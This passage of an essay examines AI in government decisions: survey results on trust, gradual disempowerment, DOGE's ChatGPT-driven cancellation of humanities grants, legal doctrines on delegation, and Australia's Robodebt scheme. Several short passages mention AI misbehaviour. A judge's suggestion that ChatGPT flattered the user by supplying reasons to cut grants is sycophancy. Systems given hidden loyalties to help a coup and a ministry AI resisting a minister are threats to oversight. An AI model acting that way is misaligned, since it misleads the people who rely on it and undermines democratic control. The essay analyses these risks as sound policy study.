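The researchers tested the public's side of this problem in a survey experiment with 1,198 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant read descriptions of government handling tax returns, welfare claims and bail, each in one of five randomly chosen versions. One version described human officials who were careful but slow and sometimes made mistakes. Another described a fast and accurate AI system. The other three added a problem to the AI version: the state could no longer manage without the system,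 people had no practical way to challenge it, or nobody could see how it reached its decisions.

After each description, participants rated two statements about trust in government and two about losing control, such as whether "anonymous forces" made the decisions that affected their lives. The table gives the average scores on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Version | Trust in government | Sense of losing control |
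|---|---|---|
| Human officials | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits only | 3.71 | About 4.5 |
| AI on which the state depends | Lower than for human officials | 5.43 |
| AI that people cannot easily challenge | Lower than for human officials | 5.36 |
| AI with hidden reasoning | Lower than for human officials | 5.43 |

People who read only about the benefits trusted the government more but felt they had less control. Among those who read about dependence, 82 per cent scored above the midpoint on loss of control, compared with 45 per cent of those who read about human officials. In each group that read about one of the three problems, about two-thirds or slightly more wanted the state to use less AI.

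The wording probably accounts for some of the drop in trust. In the tax version about dependence, the authority had laid off many of its auditors, could not find the cause of a systematic error and was "at the mercy of the AI system". No participants read an equally harsh account of human officials, such as an office that lost files and ignored appeals, so some of them may have been reacting to bad government, with or without AI. The experiment also took only a few minutes. It shows how people react to a description of failure, but it does not show that success with AI leads to failure.

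People can also think officials have more control than they do. A ministry that had officials sign all 2,000 budget lines, spending 72 seconds on each, might reassure the public without giving anyone more say over the figures.

### A state that needs fewer people

Kulveit and colleagues take the argument from single ministries to whole states. They call the risk gradual disempowerment, by which they mean that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government step by step, without any AI system trying to seize power. Their case about states has roughly four premises:

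1. States serve their people partly because they need them as taxpayers, workers, soldiers and officials.
2. AI could take over most of this work and produce most of the wealth that governments tax.
3. A state that needs its people less has less reason to serve them and less to fear if they refuse to cooperate.
4. Elections and courts would not make up for this loss, because they would keep their form while AI systems did more and more of the drafting, interpreting and enforcing of laws.

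They conclude that people could keep voting while the state became less and less accountable to them. Tax revenue illustrates the third premise. If taxes on wages bring in 70 per cent of a government's revenue and half the workforce refuses to pay, the government loses 35 per cent of its income. If taxes on AI companies have grown so that wage taxes bring in only 10 per cent, the same protest costs it 5 per cent.

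Kulveit and colleagues cite as evidence states that live on oil revenue, which tend to depend less on their citizens and to buy the loyalty of elites and the army. The comparison is suggestive, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Retired people are another difficulty for the argument. In Spain, pensions and services for older people take the largest share of social spending, although most of the recipients no longer work and few could fight. Their votes seem to protect them well. A defender of the argument could reply that retired people have not yet had to rely on their votes alone, because the state still needs their working children and today's workers defend pensions they expect to draw.

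Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI risk, makes a different objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He agrees that most people could lose influence, but doubts that everyone would. If AI systems reliably do what their users want, the heads of governments and AI companies can ask the AI whether a policy will make them lose power, and change course if it will. He guesses that a future in which all people lose power to reliable AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power among a few people or a catastrophe caused by AI that pursues the wrong goals. He also thinks a slow process leaves time to respond, and that handing decisions to AI could be good for people if it is more competent and less selfish than they are.

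Defenders of the argument answer that people can keep a power formally after losing it in practice. British officials still collect customs duties in the King's name, but he has no say in how the government spends them. However, English kings lost that power through a civil war, an execution and a revolution, so the example doesn't show that officials could lose control without noticing. A better reply is that a government's AI might not serve the official who relies on it. A system trained to advance the finance ministry's interests might resist a minister who wanted to shrink the ministry, as human officials sometimes do, and she would be relying on the same system for advice about whether it was resisting her.

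In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios include the feedback that makes each loss of control lead to the next, but leave out the politics that could reverse the trend, such as strikes, protests, new laws or changes of government. Recent events support him. South Korea's legislature took official status away from AI textbooks within months of their launch, and the two largest American school districts restricted pupils' use of AI.

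But all those reversals came early, while schools still had teachers and printed books to go back to. They show that people notice AI and push back, so a gradual loss of control is unlikely to go unopposed. They are weaker evidence that a finance ministry could reverse course after losing two-thirds of its analysts. Voters might demand a return to human budgeting and find that nobody could do it.

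### Who gains what officials lose

When officials in practice stop deciding the 2,000 budget lines, power over the budget passes to whoever can change the AI system's objective. That could be the minister's private office if it writes the instructions, the supplier if it retrains the model, or a single programmer, as at Veterans Affairs. If nobody reviews the objective again, no one gains much power, and the ministry keeps following priorities that an earlier government chose.

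In other cases, people at the top are likely to gain power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that leaders have always needed many others to carry out their orders, which has limited what they can do. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can leak a plan or resign. If AI systems do those jobs, a leader could make the systems loyal to one person instead of the law. Someone who helps build the systems could also give them a hidden loyalty, or a small group could keep the most capable ones to itself.

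In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power, and an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building. The coup collapsed within three days. Such refusals are less likely when a plan needs fewer people. If an unlawful plan needs 500 people and each has a 1 per cent chance of refusing or exposing it, the chance that all of them go along is 0.99 to the power of 500, or less than 1 per cent. If AI reduces the number to 20, the chance rises to 82 per cent. Real people influence one another, so the true difference would be smaller, but the chance would still rise.

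The legal scholar Michael Livermore thinks that democracy needs this kind of resistance every day, not only during coups. In *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (The Regulatory Review, 2025), he uses "algocracy" more narrowly than usual, for systems in which algorithms support officials who still argue, object and delay. He uses "algoarchy" for systems that have removed every opportunity for officials to do so, so that orders from the top meet no resistance. In his view, having isolated workers click "approve" would not prevent algoarchy, because they would have no colleagues to argue with and no real chance to refuse. Better algorithms would not prevent it either, and might make it more tempting.

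Livermore accepts that Albania, with its history of corruption, may have a good case for using algorithms in procurement. But he points out that officials who award contracts can also respond to local communities and build alliances that challenge the government, and that an algorithm may not distinguish this from favouring a cousin. This seems the weakest part of his argument, because a firm that made the best bid would have a fair complaint whether it lost the contract to a politically useful rival or to an official's cousin.

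### When officials obstruct elected governments

The opposite complaint is that officials already resist too much. Voters choose a government to carry out its programme, and an unelected official who delays it is overruling them. President Trump relied on this argument in a January 2025 order intended to make career employees who work on policy easier to dismiss. He argued that career employees had resisted and undermined their leaders' policies. On this view, an AI system that promptly carried out lawful instructions would give voters more control.

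Resistance by officials has also blocked democratic decisions. After Congress passed laws in 1957 and 1960 to protect Black Americans' right to vote, many local registrars in the South used their discretion to keep turning Black citizens away. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 helped to carry out Congress's decision by letting the federal government send its own examiners to register voters in the registrars' place. Livermore writes that even an elected legislature should meet resistance, but he does not say how much, or how a government could overcome resistance like the registrars'.

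The Soviet unit refused to help overthrow a government, while the registrars refused to apply the law. That difference helps us judge them afterwards, but an official often has to decide before any court has ruled on whether an order is lawful. A government that wants the protection of refusals like the unit's will therefore have to tolerate some like the registrars'.

Relying on many officials need not hinder lawful policies as much as unlawful ones, though. Five hundred officials are as likely to leak a lawful policy as an unlawful one, but a leak can wreck a plot that depends on secrecy, while a minister can defend a lawful policy in public and give the work to someone else. Governments can therefore keep much of the protection by ensuring that several people see an order and are free to report it, without letting each of them block it. This matters most in work that a leader could turn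 against voters, such as policing, running elections and choosing whose taxes to investigate. It matters much less in work such as finding typing errors in tax returns, which a ministry can automate with very little loss of protection.

Developers could also train AI systems to refuse clearly unlawful orders, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend. One system could then refuse such orders in every ministry at once, which human officials could never organise. But somebody has to decide which orders the system should refuse. If the supplier decides and defines them too broadly, the system could stop an elected government more completely than the registrars did.

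## Who answers in law for an AI-made decision

If an official signs a decision that a machine largely made, a court may later have to determine whose decision it was. An American judge faced this question in a case about humanities grants. In early April 2025 the US government ended more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, that its National Endowment for the Humanities had awarded to scholars, museums and other organisations. Two employees of DOGE, the cost-cutting group that also reviewed contracts at Veterans Affairs, chose which grants to end, partly by asking ChatGPT about them. Grantees and scholarly associations sued, and on 7 May 2026 they won.

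### How the government chose the grants

By law, the endowment's chairperson awards grants after hearing from a council of private citizens with a record in the humanities. In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). The endowment's staff rated the DEI connection of each grant awarded since January 2021 as high, medium, low or "not applicable". DOGE's Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh arrived on 12 March. Colleen McMahon (2026), the judge in the case, notes in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* that both were in their twenties and had no experience of government or of running grants.

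Fox used ChatGPT to find more grants to cut among those the staff had cleared. He submitted each grant's short description with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and asked for a yes or no with an explanation, in under 120 characters total. He did this with 1,162 descriptions, according to the American Council of Learned Societies' *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Fox did not define DEI and testified that he did not know how ChatGPT understood the term. Neither man read the grant applications.

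The answer was yes for restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany, publishing an edition of ancient Roman laws, and digitising old Boston Pops concert broadcasts. It was also yes for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre of 1873, an attack on Black Americans, because the film dealt with an event that had affected Black civil rights.

Fox merged ChatGPT's answers with the staff's ratings into a list of 1,057 "DEI" grants. Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI could not go on the list to keep, so a "yes" from ChatGPT left a grant no chance of surviving. He and Fox also cancelled all but about 40 of the roughly 460 grants awarded under President Biden that did not have the DEI label. One of those they kept was for the papers of George Washington.

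The endowment's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, tried to save some of the grants. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that ending a grant was unjustified if the stated reason showed no connection with DEI, but conceded that the decision was DOGE's. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice, and Fox sent the notices from an email account outside the agency, with McDonald's name typed at the bottom. McDonald had allowed this but did not know that ChatGPT had supplied the reasons.

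### Why the judge ruled against the government

McMahon struck down the cancellations on three grounds, none of which forbids the government to use AI. The simplest was that DOGE had no authority over the grants. Congress gave that power to the chairperson, and a presidential order cannot give it to DOGE. In another case, the government had told the Supreme Court that DOGE's role was "purely advisory". The judge called McDonald's signature a "fig leaf". Fox and Cavanaugh would have lacked the power to end the grants even if they had read every application carefully.

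The cancellations also violated the right to free speech. The judge accepted that a new government may set its own lawful priorities for future grants, but held that it may not take back grants because it dislikes the views it sees in them, or because it associates them with a previous administration. Some of the labels were absurd, but that made no difference because the government had acted on the views it thought it saw.

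On equal protection, she found that the government had used race, ethnicity, religion, sex and other protected characteristics as reasons to end grants. Some of the evidence did not involve AI. Before he met the agency's leaders, Fox had searched grant descriptions for words such as "indigenous" and "gay". Much of the rest came from ChatGPT's explanations, which Fox endorsed under oath. He agreed with the label on the Colfax film because it focused on "a singular race".

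Government lawyers argued that the cuts lawfully carried out the president's directives, as Collins (2026) reports in *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*. They also denied any free-speech problem, because they said any classification by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon replied that "there is no distinction to be drawn here between the Government and ChatGPT." DOGE's employees had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. The government could not name one case in which Fox had rejected ChatGPT's answer and spared a grant. McMahon compared the government's excuse to a lawyer blaming AI for invented citations in a brief.

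That passage is part of her legal reasoning, because it answers a defence. Some of her other remarks about AI carry less weight, such as her suggestion that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated question that Fox wanted reasons to end grants, and produced them to satisfy him. The ruling does not depend on this suggestion, and the evidence for it is mixed. The thin explanations fit it, but ChatGPT evidently did not say yes every time, because Fox's combined list was shorter than the set of descriptions he submitted. One could test the suggestion by asking the same model whether each grant was unrelated to DEI and comparing the answers.

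She also did not decide whether the method was too careless to be lawful. US courts can set aside an agency's decision as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency did not reason properly, but she made no final ruling on the claims under that law. Her judgment therefore leaves open whether the right official could lawfully use a one-line prompt for a neutral purpose.

The government appealed on 6 July 2026, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities* still listed the case as ongoing in late August. In November the Supreme Court declined to hear a dispute over University of California research grants that were also cancelled because of DEI, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants*. Such a refusal does not decide which side is right. McMahon is a trial judge, so her ruling does not bind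 other courts, and the appeals court could overturn it.

Her order makes the government withdraw the notices and stops it from moving the money elsewhere because of them. It does not require immediate payment or award damages. The plaintiffs sued Fox and Cavanaugh only in their official capacities, and did not sue OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The ruling also came late for some grantees. The term of the historian Benjamin Holtzman's grant, which barred him from teaching while he wrote a book, had ended in August 2025.

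### Authority and responsibility

The judge's reasoning implies that an AI system cannot give officials a power that the law has not given them, because the system has no legal power to pass on. The reasoning also implies that officials remain responsible if they chose the system, told it what to look for and acted on the results. Albania's decree on its AI minister is consistent with this, since it made the prime minister responsible for the system.

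Courts elsewhere have not always held governments to what their machines produce. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian tax official entered details into a template system, which generated a letter telling a taxpayer that he would owe no further interest if he paid a lump sum by a certain date. He paid, and the tax office then said the letter was a mistake. The judges sided with the tax office by two to one, holding that a decision requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion and that no official had gone through one.

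If courts applied that view to an AI allocator, a region might be unable to rely on the sum it had been promised, or even to challenge it, because legally nobody would have made a decision. Parliament could prevent this by stating in the statute that the allocator's output counts as the minister's decision. That seems fairer, because the government chose the system and can check its letters before they go out, while the recipient has to accept them as written.

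Responsibility is also harder to assign when a system does something that no official asked for. Fox asked about DEI and endorsed the answers. Suppose instead that a ministry asks a model to rank regions by need, and the ranking favours regions where most people share one religion, without disclosing this. Tests have found small hidden influences of this kind in models' loan decisions. In the United States, someone bringing an equal-protection claim usually has to show that the government classified people openly or meant to discriminate. The disfavoured regions would have a strong case if a court treated the model's classification as the government's own, but they would probably lose if it required an official to have intended the result. McMahon did not have to choose between these approaches.

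Her ruling on authority would also have been much harder to reach if McDonald had run the prompts himself and freely adopted the list. The constitutional objections would have remained, because they concern the reasons for the cuts and apply to anyone in government.

### A statute that names an AI allocator

DOGE lost partly because no statute gave it power over the grants. Congress could give an AI system such power by statute, for example to divide a school-building fund among the states. But the nondelegation doctrine limits how far Congress may delegate the federal legislative power the Constitution gives it. Since 1928 the Supreme Court has asked whether a law contains an "intelligible principle" to guide whoever receives the power.

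The test is lenient. The Court has struck down laws for lack of such a principle only twice, both times in 1935. It has accepted instructions as loose as one to set "fair and equitable" prices. An instruction to move as many pupils as possible out of poor buildings would be far more precise. Even an instruction to a language model to divide the money fairly might pass.

But the Court developed this test for powers held by people. The Constitution also allows only properly appointed officers to exercise significant federal power, and nobody can appoint a computer program to an office. *United States v. Arthrex* (2021) suggests a way round this. The Court held that patent judges could not make final rulings on whether a patent was valid unless a superior confirmed by the Senate could review them. It let the head of the patent office review the rulings, and said that the head did not have to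 review every case.

In *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court accepted a larger role for outside help. The commission runs a fund that subsidises telephone and internet services, and a private company projects how much the fund will need each quarter. Those projections take effect if the commission does nothing for 14 days. On the five degrees of delegation, this is close to deciding subject to veto. Critics complained that the commission rubber-stamped the company's figures. The Court upheld the arrangement by six votes to three, reasoning that the company's role was advisory because the commission had the final say.

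Together these cases suggest that Congress could give an AI allocator a large role as long as an appointed official could overrule it. This protects the official's formal authority but does little for her real authority, because she can still legally overrule the AI even if she has only 72 seconds for each line of a budget.

In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), the legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued that machine learning could fit within the nondelegation doctrine. A programmer has to state the algorithm's objective mathematically, so the objective is at least as intelligible as the usual wording of a statute. Courts worry about giving public power to private companies because companies may serve themselves, but an algorithm has no financial interests of its own. Coglianese and Lehr compared the algorithm to a measuring instrument that an agency uses while remaining in charge.

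The comparison suits the school-fund optimiser, whose objective parliament can read and vote on. It suits a language model less well, because many of the model's priorities come from training by a company that does have financial interests. Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger argue in *Procurement as Policy* (2019) that agencies often make policy without noticing when they buy such systems, because they treat choices built into the design as technical details. This also happened with the Veterans Affairs tool, even though the government wrote the instructions itself.

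Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron object more broadly in *The Automated Administrative State* (2021) that officials weaken the case for giving agencies power when they pass their decisions to systems they do not understand. Legislatures give agencies that power largely because agency officials have expertise and can respond to new circumstances. The argument is strong against a ministry that has lost most of its analysts, but weaker against one that uses an accurate roof predictor and keeps its inspectors, because knowing when to trust a good instrument is also a form of expertise.

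### Officials who give up their discretion

Another legal rule comes closer to protecting real authority. If the law gives a choice to an official, she must make it herself or through her own staff. An English court applied this rule in *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970). The housing minister had refused a company permission to dig for sand and gravel on farmland because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The judge quashed the refusal because Parliament had given the decision to the housing minister, and he had in effect let his colleague make it.

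American law has a similar rule. In *United States Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), a federal appeals court said that an agency may take advice from outsiders but may not rubber-stamp their decisions. A minister who announced that she would always sign the allocator's division would probably break the rule in either country. She could still accept the division in most years. English courts let officials follow a policy if they stay willing to hear anyone with something new to say, so she would have to consider a region's evidence that the data on its roofs were wrong.

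The rule is hard to enforce against a minister who signs everything without making such an announcement. The housing minister put his policy in the letter refusing permission, and McDonald conceded in an email that the decision was DOGE's. Without evidence like this, American courts generally presume that officials did their job properly and are reluctant to let anyone question them about their thinking.

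The humanities case shows that a legal challenge can depend on getting the government's documents. In July 2025 McMahon thought the plaintiffs had not yet shown that they were likely to win their claim that DOGE lacked authority. The government then produced 27 documents as its complete record, none of which mentioned AI. She ordered it to search again, and it handed over about 3,700 more, including the first to describe the use of ChatGPT. Fox and Cavanaugh also had to testify. On that evidence, she ruled that DOGE had lacked authority.

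### What Germany's parliament must decide itself

German constitutional law requires more of parliament. Under Article 80 of the constitution, a statute that lets the government make regulations must specify the content, purpose and extent of the power. The Federal Constitutional Court also holds that parliament must decide essential matters itself, especially those that affect basic rights.

German law limits what parliaments can delegate in all three fields. The federal budget must be set by statute. In 1977 the Federal Constitutional Court held that state parliaments, not education ministries alone, had to decide whether schools would teach sex education, although ministries could settle the details. In 1994 it ruled that parliament must normally approve armed deployments in advance. An AI system could advise on each of these choices, but a German parliament could not give it unlimited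 discretion to make them.

The court also requires an unbroken chain of authority from voters to everyone who exercises state power. Voters elect parliament, which elects the chancellor, and ministers appoint and instruct officials. An AI system can fit into that chain only if an official within it can direct the system and answers for what it does. Germany's general law on administrative procedure is stricter still for individual cases, allowing fully automated decisions only where a legal provision permits them and the official would have had no discretion.

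An American court would probably accept an instruction to divide the school fund fairly, if an official could overrule the result. A German court would be more likely to ask whether parliament itself had decided that a whole region could get nothing. It might still leave the matter to the ministry, because not every decision about buildings is essential. But a parliament that has to settle more questions in advance, as the stricter German rule requires, will find it harder to respond when roofs fail unexpectedly.

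### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards.

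The EU's Court of Justice has limited how far a company or ministry can use the word "solely" to avoid the rule by having a person sign each decision. Its December 2023 ruling concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman had been unable to get a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender information about her. When she asked how it had calculated her score, SCHUFA gave only a general explanation and said that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

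The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, people would be left without an explanation, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency, which could, would say that it had made no decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led a bank to refuse a loan.

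This is much closer to a test of real authority than the American rulings on who may overrule whom. A court applying it would look at how often officials depart from a system's recommendation and what happens when they do. By that standard, ChatGPT's "yes" would probably have counted as a decision, because it left no chance of keeping the grant.

### Choices that affect everyone

Article 22 is much less useful against choices made for a whole society. It protects people when someone uses their personal data to make a decision about them. The school fund needs only the number of pupils and the state of the buildings in each region, so a child in the south who gets no new classroom would have no claim. Human review of her case could not help much either, because giving her a safe school would mean taking money from another region.

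The GDPR does not cover national defence, so it could not limit an AI system's role in sending a fleet abroad. It can apply to an AI tutor, which uses personal data. A pupil kept on the same unit all year by the software might have a claim if a court thought the effect on her was serious enough. She might then get a teacher to review her progress, but the same settings would still apply in every other school.

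The US Supreme Court drew a similar line in two cases from Denver. In 1908 it held that a few landowners were entitled to a hearing before the city charged them for paving a street. In 1915, in *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization*, it rejected a demand for a hearing after Colorado raised the taxable value of all property in Denver by 40 per cent. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that when a rule affects many people, their rights are protected "by their power, immediate or remote, over those who make the rule".

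That answer makes sense when voters can replace the people who make the rule. It is less reassuring if the rule comes from a supplier's training choices, because voters can remove the minister but the next one may buy the same model. Voters would need a parliament that can change the model's objective or stop using it.

Even the successful humanities case had this limit. The grantees could sue because each had lost a particular award. In 2025 McMahon dismissed their broader complaints about closed programmes, staff cuts and the effect on future funding, partly because the plaintiffs had not shown the kind of injury needed to sue. The scholarly associations appealed that August, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, and ACLS (2026), one of the associations, said the appeals court would hear them on 29 May 2026. If the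 dismissal stands, a government that used AI to set next year's priorities would be much harder to sue than one that used it to cancel this year's grants, although setting priorities could affect many more people.

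## Finding and reversing mistakes

Courts can do little for people harmed by a budget or curriculum that applies to everyone, so parliaments and voters usually have to correct it. The philosopher Karl Popper thought we should judge political institutions by how well they allow such corrections. According to NZ Skeptics' *Popper's Theory of Democracy* (2023), his book *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) replaced the question of who should rule with the question of how to keep bad or incompetent rulers from doing too much damage. His criterion of democracy, which *The Flattering Myth* quotes, was that the government "can be dismissed by the ruled without bloodshed". He did not expect elections to produce wise policies. According to the United States Studies Centre's *The writer who warned against rising authoritarianism*, he valued democratic institutions because they give people a formal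 way to get rid of rules as well as rulers.

A decision-maker who makes more mistakes can still do better on Popper's test. Suppose a finance ministry gets 8 decisions in 100 badly wrong and corrects each after a year, while an AI system gets 4 wrong but nobody corrects them for three years. If an uncorrected mistake costs 1 million a year, the ministry's mistakes cost 8 million and the system's cost 12 million. The system would do better only if people could correct its mistakes in under two years.

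### Removing a system

A government can switch off software without hurting anyone, so software seems to pass Popper's test easily. If the government switched off the allocator that divides the school-building fund, though, 900 million would go unspent unless parliament had another way to divide it. The law could name a fallback, such as last year's division or an older formula, and the ministry would need staff who could apply it.

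Parliament could instead keep the software and change its objective, although it has less control over a language model's priorities than over an optimiser's. The fault may also lie with the people who set the objective. A minister who wanted the south to get nothing could write that priority into any replacement for the allocator until voters removed her. A government therefore needs to know what caused a bad decision to determine whether to replace the software, the objective or the minister.

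Kuypers proposes extending Popper's criterion to include the time and resources that replacement takes, because even peaceful ways of making decisions can be slow and wasteful. By that standard, a parliament that can lawfully shut down an AI allocator but would need five years to rebuild the old budget office has only weak control. South Korea was able to demote its AI textbooks within months partly because schools still had printed ones.

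Error correction has four stages: detecting a wrong decision, tracing its cause, reversing the decision, and changing the procedure that produced it. An Australian welfare scheme shows that a government can detect a mistake early and still take years to reverse it. The scheme dealt with individual benefit claims, but its errors came from one rule that officials applied nationwide.

### How Robodebt worked

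The automated scheme known as Robodebt began in 2015 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Australian law based a person's benefit on what she earned each fortnight. The tax office had only the totals that employers reported, often for a whole year. The scheme divided an employer's total evenly among the fortnights it covered. If the average was higher than the income a person could have without losing benefit, the system treated her as overpaid, according to the royal commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

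Suppose, to simplify the real rules, that a benefit pays $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A student works for 13 fortnights at $2,000 each and claims nothing. She then studies for 13 fortnights, earns nothing and correctly receives $7,800 in benefits. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. At that income, her benefit would have been

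600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = $150.

The system calculates that she was overpaid by $450 in each of 13 fortnights and bills her for $5,850, plus a 10 per cent penalty of $585, although she owes nothing.

Averaging would have given the right answer for someone who earned $1,000 every fortnight, but it was a poor assumption for people on benefits, many of whom had irregular work. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out that students were especially likely to have uneven incomes because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

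For years before Robodebt, officials used a mismatch between tax and benefit records only as a reason to investigate. Each year they picked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files, contacted the people involved and, if necessary, asked their employers for details. Under Robodebt, people had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips up to five years old, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months.

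The government planned to review 866,857 possible overpayments from three tax years. From September 2016 it sent 20,000 notices a week, as many cases as officials had previously reviewed in a year. Pilots had shown that only about 40 per cent of people contacted the department, so it could expect to settle most cases by averaging. By late January 2017 the system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those it had processed.

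The calculation was easy to check, so readable code alone would not have prevented the harm. People first had to know which rule the department had applied, and the debt notices did not explain it. Even Peter Whiteford, a professor of social policy who warned about averaging in 2017, remembers thinking "they can't possibly have done that", according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*.

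### Why early warnings did not stop it

In late 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers advised the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal sent to the cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and said the scheme needed no new legislation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, an official at the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, had intentionally misled Social Services officers while they prepared the proposal.

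By January 2017, newspapers had published many stories about false debts, and the country's main body for welfare charities had explained the flaw in averaging to the minister. The royal commission thought the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme then. Instead, ministers attacked the critics in the media and insisted that the method had not changed.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, opened an inquiry. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Serena Wilson, a senior Social Services official, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the system's rules accurately reflected the law. Ministers and officials used the report to answer critics for years, which made the scheme harder to stop.

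People could also challenge their debts at a tribunal, and many won. Between 2016 and 2022, tribunal members questioned the legal basis for averaging in 431 decisions and accepted it in about 114, according to *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* by the judge Kyrou (2024). In March 2017 one member, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt.

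The tribunal had found the cause of the errors, but the department applied each ruling only to the case concerned and kept averaging everyone else's income. It never appealed. In May 2018 an internal recommendation warned that an appeal would put the method "squarely into the public arena". The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, and the department did not mention its defeats in later cases, so each claimant had to make the argument from the beginning. Nobody told the head of the department about the defeats either.

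The government had a financial reason not to examine Robodebt closely. It expected the package containing the scheme to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through the scheme itself, and admitting the flaw would have left a gap in the budget. In August 2018 a law firm sent the department draft advice that averaging was not permissible. The department neither asked for a final version nor acted on the draft.

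Two Federal Court cases ended the practice. In the first, the department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to avoid a ruling. It also consulted the Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer, who advised in September 2019 that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. The government conceded the second case. In November 2019 it announced that it would stop raising debts solely from averages, nearly five years after the first legal warning and 32 months after Carney's ruling.

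### Refunds, findings and compensation

The Australian government decided in 2020 to refund $746 million to about 381,000 people affected by Robodebt, and wrote off debts totalling $1.751 billion. Refunds could not undo the rest of the harm. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that some people had gone without food or fallen deeply into debt, and that some had died by suicide.

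A royal commission, set up after a change of government in 2022, reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". It referred six people to the anti-corruption body. In 2026 that body found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and cleared the other four, including the former minister Scott Morrison. It did not refer anyone for prosecution, partly because key admissions made during its investigation were inadmissible in a criminal court.

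In June 2026 the Federal Court approved $475 million in compensation for about 125,000 robodebt victims, an average of $3,800 each. The payments were due by the end of the year, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. SBS News puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion, well above the savings it had expected from the whole package.

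### What Australia changed

The commission made 57 recommendations. The Australian Government counted 56 and said it accepted them all, some only in principle. The clearest improvement is to the tribunal, whose replacement must publish decisions with important legal conclusions and can compel a department to attend a hearing. Its president must report recurring problems to ministers. Kyrou believes these powers would have led the tribunal to act against Robodebt by March 2017, but acknowledges a department could try to avoid a ruling by settling.

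Reform of automated decision-making has been slower. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a common legal framework for automated decisions, publication of the rules and algorithms for experts to examine, and a body to audit them. In July 2026 the government was still asking the Attorney-General to develop the framework. Only four of 23 agencies with permission to automate decisions disclosed that they did so, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

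By then Australia had another dispute over an automated system. Since November 2025 an algorithm has decided how much support older people receive at home. Human assessors enter the information but cannot change the result. They had expected to be able to override it, but the government removed that power when the programme began, HelloCare (2026) reports. The government did not trial the algorithm before introducing it, according to the Aged Care Guide. The same publication reports that reviewers changed or set aside 132 decisions and upheld 92. The failure rate is probably lower among all decisions than among those reviewed, because people with good reason to complain are more likely to ask for a review.

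In October 2026 the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. The government expects to offer a review for exceptional circumstances from January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). If it does, a partial remedy will have taken 14 months, far less time than under Robodebt. Complaints now seem to reach parliament and the Ombudsman faster, but the government still let an untested system make decisions nationwide. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports that Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill in September to require human override for high-risk automated decisions across government.

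### One flaw in fifty regions

Robodebt spread a single mistake across a country. Suppose instead that 50 regions each divide school money by their own method, and that each method independently has a 0.04 probability of a serious flaw. The expected number of flawed methods is 50 × 0.04 = 2, and the probability that all 50 are flawed is 0.04⁵⁰, or about 10⁻⁷⁰.

If all 50 regions instead use one model, with a 0.04 probability of a flaw that affects them all, the expected number of affected regions is still 0.04 × 50 = 2. But the actual number is either zero or 50.

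| | 50 independent methods | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of flawed regions | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that no region has a flaw | 13% | 96% |
| Chance that at least ten do | About 1 in 40,000 | 4% |
| Chance that all 50 do | Practically zero | 4% |

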